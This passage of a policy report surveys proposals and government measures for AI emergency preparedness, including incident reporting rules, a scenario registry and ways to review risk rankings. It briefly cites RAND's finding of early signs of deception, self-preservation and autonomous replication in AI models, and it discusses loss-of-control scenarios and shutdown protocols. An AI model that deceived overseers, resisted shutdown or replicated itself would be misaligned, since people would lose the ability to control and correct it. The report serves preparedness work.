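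Some classes of incident still need preventive measures. Wasil and colleagues concluded that governments should concentrate on prevention in two of their three scenarios: the theft of a model's weights and the biological misuse of a publicly released model. Their reason was that nobody can take back weights that have spread.

### What AI emergency proposals recommend

The main proposals recommend similar measures for scenarios chosen in different ways. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, when the main US reporting duties came from an executive order by President Biden. They chose three scenarios for plausibility and did not rank them. In the loss-of-control scenario, the government's first steps within 48 hours would be to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts.

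Their ten recommendations include a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a dedicated preparedness office and frequent drills. They also suggest plans with simple flowcharts and contact details for people at AI companies and computing providers. A contact list would probably help in all three scenarios, which is a reason to compile one before ranking the scenarios.

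In their 2025 report for RAND, Somani and colleagues studied only loss of control. They considered it increasingly plausible because researchers had found early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in AI models. Their recommendations include an agreed definition, criteria for detection, containment measures that developers can use quickly, and protection for whistleblowers. The definition was still in question in February 2026, when a British minister was asked how her department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition, according to Parallel Parliament.

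The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took a broader view in *Preparing for AI security incidents* (2025). It focused on major incidents such as disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors, and drew on Covid-19 to argue for preparing for unlikely but very harmful events. According to Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre found that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It recommended mandatory reporting of serious incidents and emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models.

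The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that officials might pull levers in a crisis and find them attached to nothing. He described emergency preparedness as a way to cope if governments do not regulate the models themselves and dangerous ones spread more widely than anyone would like. That is a good argument for having some legal authority ready, but it doesn't show how broad the authority should be, which depends on how often officials would use it wrongly.

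Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Organisations might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

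A registry could expose problems that no single organisation's plan would show. For example, a hospital might plan to call a laboratory for help, while the laboratory expects a government agency to handle all outside calls. Mengesha recognises that companies or officials might try to influence the choice of scenarios, and that organisations might file impressive plans they could never carry out. Surprise drills would be a reasonable way to test whether organisations can carry out their plans. The minimum version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis.

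Other proposals address specific parts of preparedness. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require AI providers to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours, so that the agency could coordinate containment if necessary. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies share the accident scenarios from their own safety analyses, which governments could use for plans and exercises. Chatham House (2026) recommends shutdown protocols and diplomatic back-channels similar to Cold War "red phones". It also recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, because decision-makers will have little time to negotiate once one starts.

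### What governments have adopted

China has gone furthest in putting AI into national emergency plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country's February 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidance for providers of generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

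Zhang and colleagues caution that Chinese AI rules mostly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards in advance. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* urges Australia to plan nationally for AI incidents, as China does.

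Europe and the United States have mainly adopted reporting rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

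These rules create part of a contact line, but only from developers to governments. They don't give a company under attack a number to call to find out whose agent is responsible, which Hugging Face lacked in July 2026. Reporting deadlines also don't help when the developer hasn't noticed an incident. The Future Society, an advocacy group, points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and says no US federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

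The Cabinet Office led a 2026 assessment of all 23 of the UK's national response capabilities, and reviewers challenged its findings for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues see this assessment as the only current route for preparing for sudden AI emergencies, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. New legislation may not provide another route. Howse (2026), in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, reports that parliamentarians found an "AI-shaped hole" in the government's cyber resilience bill.

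*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers simple criteria for comparing countries, including whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether they have held an exercise with an AI scenario or handled a real AI incident since 2024. A country could meet none of these criteria even if it had passed a strict reporting law.

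### Reviewing the ranking

A ranking needs regular review because both the risks and the preparations change. Mengesha and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that should prompt a review. They note that the US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

The team should keep a one-page record for each class, including the classes it rejected. Each record should define what counts as an event and give the period, the damage threshold, each expert's range and reasons, and the assumed saving and cost of each preparation. It should also include any strong disagreement and the date of the last exercise.

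Any of these events should reopen the ranking:

- an incident that does serious damage or fits none of the classes
- an unusual rise in near misses
- a model that can do something the estimates assumed was years away
- a new safeguard, or the removal of an old one
- an exercise in which a preparation fails
- six months without a review

The team should consider false alarms when it sets the number of near misses that triggers a review. Suppose each of 12 classes normally produces four near misses a quarter, and the team reviews any class that produces eight or more. Random variation alone would cause about two and a half reviews a year. Raising the threshold to ten would cut that to about one every two and a half years, but the team would take longer to notice a real increase.

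Most reviews need to cover only the affected class and the preparations that depend on it. The reviewer updates the estimates and checks whether any preparation has crossed the funding cutoff. If none has, the reviewer records the new figures and leaves the plans unchanged.

Anyone should be able to ask for a review, including outside researchers and companies that have had an incident. The people who score a class should not run the programmes that depend on its rank, and some of them should rotate each year. In an emergency, a duty officer should be able to move a class up at once. The change should lapse after 30 days unless the scoring panel confirms it. Moving a class down can wait for the full panel, since the delay usually means a few more weeks of unnecessary preparation.

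One named official should make the final decision and publish the reasons, as far as security allows. The UK has not yet decided who that would be. Mengesha and colleagues found that no UK body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would require across departments.
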